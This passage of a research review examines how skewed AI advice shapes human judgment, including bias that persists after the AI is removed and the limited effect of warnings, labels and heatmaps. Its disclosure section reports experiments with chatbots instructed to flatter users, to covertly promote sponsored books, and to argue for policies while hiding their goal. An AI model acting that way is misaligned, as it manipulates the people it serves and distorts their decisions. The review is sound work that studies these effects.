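This limits what an organisation can learn by asking its staff. Turner concludes that people's own reports of how much they relied on AI only partly capture its influence. Readers normally take a signature on a report as a sign that someone has exercised independent judgment, but it has the same weakness. KIberblick reports that the researchers want organisations to decide which choices need independent judgment and to set aside time for them. A record of the alternatives an analyst considered would be more informative than a statement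 that she had reviewed the work, but it would still not show which option she would have chosen without the agent. An employer would have to vary the agent's recommendations at random, as the trial did, to measure its effect on choices across a group of staff.

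## What remains after the advisor is gone

An organisation that finds a skew in its advisor can switch the advisor off, but its staff may keep making the same errors without it. Carryover is the skew that remains in people's judgments when they see no advice. If a tool marked candidates from one region down by four points, carryover is how much of that deduction recruiters still make after their employer removes the tool.

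### Errors that outlast the advice

Vicente and Matute knew of no earlier experiment on carryover. They tested for it with the tissue samples described earlier, where the AI mislabelled every sample with 40 per cent dark cells and no others.

The first experiment measured only the AI's direct influence. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples it got wrong, compared with 0.69 for students without it. The assisted students differed widely. Their error totals had a standard deviation of 3.2, but it would have been about 1.3 if every student had had the same 22 per cent chance of an error on each sample. Some students must therefore have followed the AI on most of these samples, while many others rarely did.

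In the second experiment, 199 adults recruited online classified 60 samples with or without the AI, and then everyone classified another 25 alone. On the kind of sample that the AI got wrong, the assisted group's error rate was 35 per cent with the AI and 18 per cent after it was gone. The unassisted group's rates were 6 and 5 per cent. The AI added 29 errors per 100 of these samples while it was present, and 13 of those remained after it was gone.

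The skew also spread to a kind of sample that the AI had never labelled. The unaided phase included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. People who had worked with the AI put 58 per cent of these in the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 43 per cent for those who had not.

The third experiment tested whether working alone first would protect people. All 197 participants classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, in one of two orders. Those who began alone misclassified 7 per cent of the critical samples, then 37 per cent once they had the AI, so working alone first gave them no visible protection. Those who began with the AI misclassified 37 per cent with it and 33 per cent without it, although the screen told them it was off. About 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

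Two later studies also found that errors carried over after the AI was removed. *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) repeated the second experiment with 86 medical students. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) included a group that never had the AI. The last column of the table shows the number of extra errors people made after the AI was removed, divided by the number they made while they had it.

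| Participants | Errors with AI | Errors of comparison group | Errors after AI was removed | Errors of comparison group | Share of extra errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 adults, 2023 | 35% | 6% | 18% | 5% | 45% |
| 197 adults, 2023 | 37% | 7% | 33% | 7% | 87% |
| 86 medical students, 2025 | 35% | 1% | 26% | 1% | 74% |
| 162 adults, 2026 | 35% | 4% | 24% | 6% | 58% |

Both comparisons in the second row use the people who worked alone first. The last row leaves out participants who read a warning about AI errors before getting the AI's help. Their error rate was 15 per cent once they worked alone. The shares are imprecise, but in every experiment a substantial part of the skew remained after the advice stopped.

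Good advice can have a lasting effect too. On the samples that the AI had labelled correctly, the medical students who had used it made almost no errors when they later worked alone, while the control group made errors on about 2 per cent. The task was so easy that the students had little room to improve.

That ease also makes the results harder to apply to hospitals. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology told Scientific American that the premise of the 2023 study "is not consistent with medical imaging". People don't need an AI for a task they do almost perfectly alone. A harder task might produce more carryover, because people would have less evidence of their own to rely on, but experienced radiologists' years of training might reduce it.

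### From a slight human lean to a larger one

A skew often starts with people, since models learn from human decisions. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed one from people into a model and back into other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in all. In the first, each picture showed 12 faces together for half a second, and participants judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. In exactly half of the pictures, the faces were more sad.

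1. Fifty people judged 100 pictures each. They answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.
2. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new pictures, it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.
3. Fifty other people judged 150 pictures alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more with the model. For each picture they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could change theirs.

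The model leaned towards "sad" more than the people it learnt from because their answers were noisy. If the answers were random except that 53 per cent of them were "sad", the pictures would not help predict them, and a model would be most accurate by labelling every picture "sad". The network did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels of this kind. When they trained it on correct labels with 3 per cent switched to "sad", its lean stayed at 3 points. The real answers, which were right 63 per cent of the time, fell between these extremes.

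People who worked with the model changed their answer in 33 per cent of the cases where its answer differed from theirs. But their first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's answer for that picture, also shifted towards "more sad". The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of 50 pictures to 61.4 per cent in the last, and averaged 56.3 per cent overall.

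Glickman and Sharot do not report what share of the model's lean people absorbed, but a simple calculation from their figures gives it:

share absorbed = (56.3 − 49.9) / (65.3 − 49.9) = 0.42

For the last block alone, the share is 0.75. These people now leaned more than twice as far as the people whose answers had trained the model. The researchers ran this loop only once, so they could not show whether the lean would keep growing if a new model learnt from the new answers.

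The first answers also don't measure carryover alone, because the model was still present. Some participants may have answered "sad" because they expected the model to give that answer and wanted to avoid disagreeing with it.

### Human partners and swapped labels

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the model. Fifty participants studied answers from the first group and then judged new pictures, calling 55 per cent of them more sad. Another group worked with these people's answers and showed no detectable change in their own. In two more versions, the researchers misled participants about whether their partner was a person or an AI.

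| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Partner's lean above 50% | Rise in participants' own "sad" answers | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI | 15 points | 6.4 points | 33% |
| Model | Person | 15 points | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 5 points | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 5 points | 0.9 points | 11% |

Glickman and Sharot conclude that people learnt the model's skew mainly because of the character of its answers, and partly because they knew the answers came from an AI. But the model leaned three times as far as the human partners, so participants had more skew to absorb. If we divide each rise in participants' skew by their partner's lean, they absorbed about 42 and 52 per cent when they believed the partner was an AI, and 25 and 18 per cent when they believed it was a person. By this measure, what participants believed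 about their partner mattered more than whether it was actually an AI.

These shares are rough estimates, especially for the human partners, whose lean was small. But they fit the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found, which may lead people to retain more of a recommendation as well as give it more weight.

### Accurate, skewed and noisy advisors

In another experiment, which separated skew from noise, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. After each estimate, they chose how much weight to give an algorithm's answer, and only then saw that answer. They could not copy the algorithm's answer into their own estimate, so any skew in their estimates came from earlier rounds.

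Participants worked with three algorithms for 30 rounds each. One was always right, another overstated the percentage by 25 points on average, and the third was wrong by about the same amount but in either direction.

Only the skewed algorithm shifted people's own estimates. People overstated the percentage by 2.7 points while working with it, up from 0.6 points at the start, so they absorbed about 8 per cent of its skew. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with the skewed algorithm alone for five blocks. The shift averaged 5 points, a fifth of the skew, and grew from block to block.

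This is much less than the share in the face experiment. One reason may be that an error of 25 points is easy to doubt.

Suppose a hiring tool scores candidates four points too low, and recruiters absorb a fifth of that skew, or 0.8 points, into their own ratings. If they give the tool's score a weight of 0.4, their final ratings are 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 4, or about 2.1 points too low, compared with 1.6 without carryover. After the employer removes the tool, the ratings are still 0.8 points too low for as long as the carryover lasts.

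Working with the accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a separate follow-up over five blocks, the improvement was 3.6 points. People therefore learn from good advice in the same way they absorb skews, and an organisation that hides an accurate advisor from its staff to prevent carryover would also lose this training effect.

The skewed algorithm left people's average error at 14.7 points, no worse than when they worked alone. Their estimates were already so noisy that a two-point shift made no visible difference. An employer who monitored only the size of errors, or who asked staff about the carryover, would miss it. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the skewed one, although the researchers measured equally large effects.

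### A few minutes of pictures

In their last main experiment, Glickman and Sharot used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and tested people after their exposure to it had ended. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85 per cent of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44 per cent of financial managers.

One hundred people repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. The six were always a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black. Half the participants then looked at the generated photographs, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, in 100 rounds. The other half looked at abstract patterns. Everyone then made the same kind of choice again.

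After one group viewed photographs for two and a half minutes, the share of its choices that went to white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. In the other group, the share fell slightly, from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points, roughly an eighth of the gap between the share of white men in people's first choices and their share in the photographs. A follow-up with small changes to the task gave similar results.

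Nobody had given these participants any advice. They may have treated the photographs as information about who works in finance, which would be reasonable if the photographs were a fair sample. The researchers had told them that an AI had made the photographs, but not that the AI showed far too many white men.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports further experiments with gender stereotypes, in which a simulated AI amplified people's existing skew in several samples of adults. The experiments compared people's judgments before and during use of the AI, so they support a direct effect but don't show whether it lasts after the AI is gone.

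### How the skew gets in

People can learn a rule from consistent examples without anyone stating it. The participants had learnt that mostly dark cells mean disease, but the AI's labels exactly fitted a slightly different rule, that a sample is positive if at least 40 per cent of its cells are dark. Someone who picked up this rule would misclassify the critical samples and call the evenly split ones positive, and the assisted groups did both more often than the others. Vicente and colleagues note that seeing samples paired with labels was enough, without any explanation of the AI's reasoning.

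Two results from the third experiment favour learning over a simpler explanation that Vicente and Matute also consider, that people had stopped looking closely and needed time to start again. Careless people should make mistakes on all the difficult samples. But when participants who had begun with the AI worked alone, they misclassified only 1 per cent of the samples with 60 per cent dark cells, which were as close to an even split as the critical samples. Their errors on the critical samples also showed no detectable decline during that phase.

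The new rule can also be described as a shifted decision threshold. In the tissue task, the threshold moved from half dark cells to somewhat under 40 per cent. In the face task, a small shift would have been enough. The first group's accuracy of 63 per cent implies that their impressions of sad and happy pictures were only about 0.66 standard deviations apart. With so much overlap, lowering the threshold for "sad" by 0.3 standard deviations raises the share of "sad" answers from 50 to 61 per cent, the level in the last block. People need not have learnt anything about faces to make this shift. They may have concluded from the model's answers that sad pictures were more common, which would justify a lower threshold.

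Anchoring on the algorithm's recent answers could have contributed to the shift in the dot experiment. But it doesn't explain as well why the shift grew over five blocks, and the tissue task had no numbers to anchor on.

If people learn the skew from examples, they should learn it faster from an advisor with little noise. Suppose a recruiter's own ratings have a spread of 20 points and a tool rates one region four points lower than she does on average. With a perfectly consistent tool, the difference reaches two standard errors after 100 applications from that region. If the tool's noise is as large as her own, it takes 200. Consistency is normally a virtue in an advisor, but it makes everything easier to absorb, including a skew. Glickman and Sharot offer consistency as one reason why AI influences people more than other people do. They did not test this directly, because no two of their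 advisors had the same skew but different amounts of noise.

### How long it lasts

The experiments tracked carryover only for minutes. Participants in the 2026 study took about 13 or 14 minutes to finish the whole task, so the part without the AI lasted only a few. Participants who saw the generated photographs made their later choices in the same session. Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish how long the effect lasts, and suggest that it may depend on how long people are exposed and how noticeable the skew is.

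SickKids, a Canadian children's hospital, describes a case covering a much longer period in *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*. Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner, examined kidney ultrasounds and also oversaw a model that predicted how serious a blockage was. The model was in a silent trial, in which its predictions were not used in patients' care, but Rickard came to anticipate them. Over three years, the share of children with the condition whom she sent for an invasive scan fell from 80 to 58 per cent.

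The hospital's researchers consider this change beneficial and attribute it to her repeated exposure to the model. They also warn that a worse model could change a clinician's practice unnoticed. The case involves one person and no comparison group, and her patients may have changed over the three years. It shows how far a person's habits may move with long exposure, but because she was still exposed to the model, it doesn't show whether they would move back afterwards.

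People's own biases seem to fade with practice. In the face task, the first group called 57 per cent of pictures "more sad" in their first block and 52 per cent in later ones. Two later groups showed the same decline while working alone. Carryover might fade in the same way, but it showed no sign of doing so over the ten critical samples in the third tissue experiment.

These studies also don't show whether feedback would remove the carryover. The medical students never learnt whether an answer was right, and Vicente and Matute mention no such feedback after the practice trials in their other experiments. Feedback helped the students in the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, but those students only had to stop trusting a source, while a person with carryover has to find the error in her own judgment. Correct answers should help in the tissue task, where every critical sample would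 reveal the same mistake. Feedback would help a recruiter much less, since she seldom learns what score an application deserved and never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

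## Warnings, accuracy figures and other disclosures

An employer that can't remove a skew from a tool can at least tell its staff about the tool. Disclosure costs little and leaves the advice in place, which helps explain why lawmakers like it. Its effect on how much of the skew people absorb depends on the information it contains.

### What users can do with a disclosure

| What the user learns | Example for a hiring tool | What she can do |
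|---|---|---|
| The advisor is a machine | "An AI produced these scores" | Apply her general beliefs about machines |
| It can err | "Some scores may be wrong" | Check more often, or give every score less weight |
| How much it errs | "Scores are typically 14 points off" | Choose a better weight for every score |
| Where it leans, which way and by how much | "Scores for this region are ten points too low" | Correct those scores and leave the rest |
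| Whose interest it serves | "The vendor earns a fee for each person hired" | Guess the direction of a skew, but not its size |

In the earlier example, the judge's estimates have a spread of 20 points, and the advisor's have a spread of 10 and a skew of 10. The advisor's typical error, combining noise and skew, is √(100 + 100), or about 14 points. The judge can use that figure to find the best weight for the advice, because the formula doesn't separate noise from skew. However, 6.7 points of skew remain in her decisions, and her mean squared error is 133. If she also learns the direction and size of the skew and subtracts it, her mean squared error falls to 80 and no skew remains.

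A rough figure for the size of the skew gives her most of the benefit. If she corrects for six of the ten points, the best weight is 0.78 and her error is 90. She does need to know the direction, because any correction the wrong way makes the skew worse, while one the right way reduces it as long as it is less than 20 points. She also needs to know where the skew occurs. If the tool marks down applicants from only one region and she adds ten points to every score, all the other applicants gain ten points they don't deserve.

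Knowing where the errors fall matters even more when the advice is a label. A user who knows only that the AI in the tissue-sample task errs one time in six has to doubt every label equally. If she knew that all its errors fell on one kind of sample, she could ignore its labels for those samples and rely on the rest.

### Labels that identify an AI

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the simplest disclosure, an "AI-generated" label, with 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and rated their support for that policy from 0 to 100 before and after. Some saw a card with the label before the conversation and a banner throughout it.

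Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants who saw the label, 98 per cent remembered it. But 98 or 99 per cent of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI, so people learned almost nothing new from the label.

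A label might matter more where people can't tell what produced a text, such as in a social media feed. The label could also make the advice more influential. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

### Warnings and accuracy figures

Vicente and Matute tested whether warnings reduce errors in the tissue-sample task, while people have the AI and after they no longer have it. In their first experiment, 175 students received the same advice but different introductions to the AI. One group read that 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 per cent were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy.

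The second experiment, with 198 adults, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. All participants, warned or not, also read that such systems can help reduce human error. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

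| Experiment | What participants read | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

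In the first experiment, the only statistically reliable difference between groups was that students who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors during the second half of their time with the AI than those who had read nothing about accuracy. No two groups differed reliably after the AI was gone. The two accuracy statements never differed reliably from each other, so the experiment gives only weak support to Vicente and Matute's advice to state the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. Kim and Song, whom they cite, had found that both kinds of statement made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, and that the wording made no difference.

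The general warning in the second experiment reliably reduced errors over the whole task. In the third, it made little difference while participants had the AI, and warned participants still made far more errors than unassisted ones. After the AI was removed, the unwarned group made reliably more errors than the unassisted group, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced carryover, but measuring the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, and those two did not differ reliably.

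The three experiments are more convincing when combined. An average that gives more weight to the more precise ones suggests that a warning or the "20% wrong" statement prevented about 11 errors per 100 of these samples with the AI and about 12 after it was removed, each with a margin of roughly six either way. Warnings therefore probably help, but people may still apply the learned rule in other cases. When participants later judged samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, warned and unwarned people put similar shares of them in the category the AI had wrongly favoured.

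The warnings may have worked by making people look more carefully, since ignorance of the error rate was not the main problem. The students who had read nothing about accuracy followed the AI's errors most often, even though they gave the best estimate of its error rate, 22 per cent against a true figure of 17. Those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35 per cent.

An accuracy figure is useful only to someone who compares it with her own accuracy. Suppose she is right on 95 per cent of samples when working alone, and the AI is right on 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, she is right in about 83 per cent of the cases where they disagree and one of them is right, so she should trust her own judgement. Figures broken down by type of case require still more thought. In the face experiment by Kovach and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's accuracy for each age group in every round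 used its advice much as the other participants did.

Warned people did not seem to reject good advice. In the first experiment, they made no more errors than the others on samples that the AI labelled correctly. Most of these were so easy that people would have done as well without the AI, so the samples with 40 per cent dark cells in the third experiment are a better test. Unassisted people misclassified 13 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent for unwarned people with the AI and 5 per cent for warned people. The warned group apparently kept most of the benefit, although differences this small could be due to chance.

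On other tasks, warnings have worked less well. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Vered and colleagues in which people followed incorrect recommendations even after learning about the AI's limitations. In another study, by Gaba and colleagues, a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair. An employer who puts the same warning on every tool may therefore get less benefit from the good ones.

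### Saying which way the advisor leans

A warning that names the direction of a skew should be more useful than one that only mentions errors. Cain's doctoral thesis, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a test in which 112 students answered questions for a chance at a $100 prize. One question asked for the population of the United States, then about 281 million. Before answering, the students saw a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too low. Another group read that the number was random, and another that its source "may have been trying" to influence them in one direction or the other.

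The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the disclosures had no detectable effect. The experiment tested four disclosures on 112 students, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But the result is plausible, because the students had little idea of the true values. Someone who knows that 422 million is too high still has to decide how much to lower it, and may not lower it enough.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, named the direction of a skew that many chatbots have. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The experiment's 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had instructions to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no label, and others saw one of three banners:

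- The first identified the chatbot as an AI.
- The second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong.
- The third also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. These banners did not reliably change how sure people were that they were right, or how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The best estimates are that people became slightly less sure they were right, by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, but the true effect could be anything from zero to a reduction of about 0.2.

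Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot influenced people by making them feel understood, and that the labels changed how people judged the chatbot but not this feeling. It is also hard for a person who knows the chatbot flatters her to work out how she would have seen the quarrel without it. Warnings about biased writing assistants left people with the same problem, and those warnings also failed.

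The experiment cannot show whether warned people would reject good advice, because the chatbot took everyone's side regardless of who was right. The labels made people less keen to use it again, which would be a drawback if the chatbot were usually helpful.

People sometimes learn about a skew and decide it is justified. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment in which people reviewed an AI's predictions about applicants and learnt that the AI was biased. The disclosures, together with explanations of the predictions, helped some participants notice and correct the bias. Others kept following the AI, and one reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Another participant, who had learnt about a bias linked to applicants' universities, changed a favourable prediction for an applicant from a women's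 college to an unfavourable one.

People who don't know whether a difference in scores between groups is an error can easily assume it reflects a real difference. A disclosure should therefore say that the scores are too low for the affected group, not just that they are lower.

None of these disclosures stated how large the skew was. The closest evidence that people can use more specific knowledge comes from forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. Showing people which features the algorithm used reduced their error by a quarter.

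### Whose interest the advisor serves

Advisors often have a financial interest in the decision, and the usual remedy is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make matters worse, because people discount the advice too little and advisors exaggerate more.

In the experiment described in Cain's thesis, 147 students acted as either judges or advisors. The judges estimated the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate answers. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisors could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Some advisors earned more when the judge's estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. Only some of the judges whose advisors earned more from overestimates learnt how those advisors were paid.

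| Average | Advisor paid for accuracy | Advisor paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Advisor paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Judge's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of judge's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Judge's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

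Advisors with a hidden interest gave advice that was $3.68 higher than that of advisors paid for accuracy, and the judges' estimates rose by $2.60, or 71 per cent of the increase. When the interest was disclosed, the advice was $7.68 higher and the estimates rose by $3.93, or 51 per cent. The judges who were told of the interest therefore absorbed a smaller share of the exaggeration but a larger dollar amount. They would have had to cut that share to 34 per cent for their estimates to be no higher than those of the judges who were not told.

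Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, study two reasons why advisors exaggerate more when the judge has been warned. Advisors may inflate their advice because they expect the judge to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The first experiment had a weakness. The students tended to undervalue the jars, so the inflated advice happened to bring the judges' average estimate very close to the true average of $18.16. Judges who knew about the conflict still made larger errors because their estimates were more scattered. The increase in exaggeration was statistically significant, but the rise in the judges' estimates was not, and their loss of earnings was borderline (p = 0.052).

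In a second experiment, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each judge kept the same advisor throughout, and the advisor wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisors paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested $236,000 when the judge did not know about the incentive and $255,000 when the judge did. Disclosure made the judges discount the advice significantly more.

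In a later replication, advisors again exaggerated more after disclosure, but the judges' estimates and discounting changed little or not at all. In the combined data from the original and the replication, disclosure left judges with less money.

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce the skew in advisors' advice when they believe that clients come first, and increase it when they believe that self-interest does. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, report six experiments showing that people may trust advice less after a disclosure but feel more pressure to follow it, because they feel obliged to help the advisor. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that disclosure can also make an advisor, in their case a blogger, seem more knowledgeable,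 although the effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

These reactions may matter less for a machine. A fixed scoring tool gives the same score with or without a disclosure beside it, and users probably feel little obligation to help it earn money. Its vendor could still change the tool if users discounted its advice more heavily, and a chatbot could change its approach if it had access to the disclosure.

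### Disclosing a chatbot's purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr prevented their chatbot from adapting in this way, so their experiment isolates the effect on users. A third group saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its goal. Their support for the policy rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They had not simply stopped listening, since they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label.

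This is the clearest reduction from any disclosure described here, though half of the chatbot's influence remained. The reduction may be hard to reproduce outside an experiment. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying. A card that quotes an order to conceal the goal comes close to this, and few real campaigns would disclose such an order. The experiment does not show how much of the reduction would remain if the card gave only the campaign's purpose.

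A more ordinary disclosure had less effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored". People chose a sponsored book 22 per cent of the time with the search engine, which listed these books near the top, and 61 per cent with a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled each of those "Sponsored", the figure was still 55.5 per cent. The reduction of nearly six points was not statistically reliable, and the true effect could be anything from a 12-point reduction to a slight increase.

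These labels showed exactly which recommendations the chatbot favoured, but many participants seem not to have registered them, perhaps because people are so used to sponsored products that they give them little attention. After the task, participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, and it fell just as much among those who had already been shown the labels.

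Neither experiment tested whether disclosure made people reject good advice. The chatbot in the political experiment used facts and evidence, so halving its influence may have weakened sound arguments along with misleading ones. In the shopping experiment, the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the rest on average, and a shopper who avoided every labelled book would have missed many that suited her.

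### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires several of these disclosures. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, although an AI label had the least effect of any disclosure in these experiments.

The duties go further for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for ranking job applicants. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. Vicente and Matute summarise Article 14, on human oversight, as requiring that a system be designed so that its overseers can understand its strengths and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of their own automation bias.

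These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, last updated on 21 October 2026, the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. The EU amended the Act in 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include hiring tools. The amendment mainly changed deadlines and supervision and kept the Act's risk-based approach, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*.

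People who learn about automation bias learn about their own tendencies, but they still don't know what is wrong with a particular tool. Training people about the bias had only a limited effect in Skitka's flight simulation.

Accuracy figures for separate groups come closer to revealing a skew, but they can still fail to show its direction. Suppose a hiring tool judges 100 applicants from each of two regions. Half of each group deserve an interview, and the tool is right about 80 applicants in each. If all its errors in one region are wrongful rejections and all those in the other are wrongful acceptances, it recommends 30 applicants from the first and 70 from the second, even though its accuracy is the same for both. A recruiter would see the skew if the provider also reported how many good applicants the tool rejects and how many weak ones it accepts in each region.

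## Changing how and when the advice is shown

An organisation can also change when the advice appears, what form it takes and what is shown beside it. The most popular change is to add an explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers of AI-powered medical software to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In theory, a doctor who sees the reasons for a recommendation will reject it when the reasons are bad.

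### Explaining a skewed diagnosis

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this theory in a 2023 trial, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately skewed one. One skewed model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

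Without AI, participants were right 73 per cent of the time. The table shows how each model changed that figure.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Skewed | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not reliably reduce the harm from the skewed models. The best estimate is that they reduced it by about two points, but the true effect could range from a slight increase to a reduction of nearly two-thirds.

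When a model relied on age, its heatmap highlighted not the lungs but the bones, which lose density with age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient without it. To discover the skew, they had to realise that the bones reveal a patient's age and that the model was treating old age as evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Participants also saw only three skewed cases each, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

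Heatmaps may not add much to good advice either. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions and 88.5 per cent when they also saw heatmaps of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. The last increase could easily be due to chance.

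### When an explanation persuades

Explanations can also make matters worse, because they usually consist of reasons to agree. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who worked with it saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted passages that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument, which the researchers had prepared for every option, including the wrong ones.

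On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time on their own, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit and harm roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations seemed to help when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

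The AI was equally likely to err in either direction on the reviews, so users had no skew to absorb. With a skewed advisor, a more persuasive explanation would make users absorb more of the skew. If adding reasons raised the weight users gave a hiring tool's scores from 0.4 to 0.5, a four-point downward skew would lower an applicant's rating by 2 points instead of 1.6. The written rationale in the pension experiment may have had this effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

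### When an explanation makes checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of a wrong answer. In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80 per cent. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

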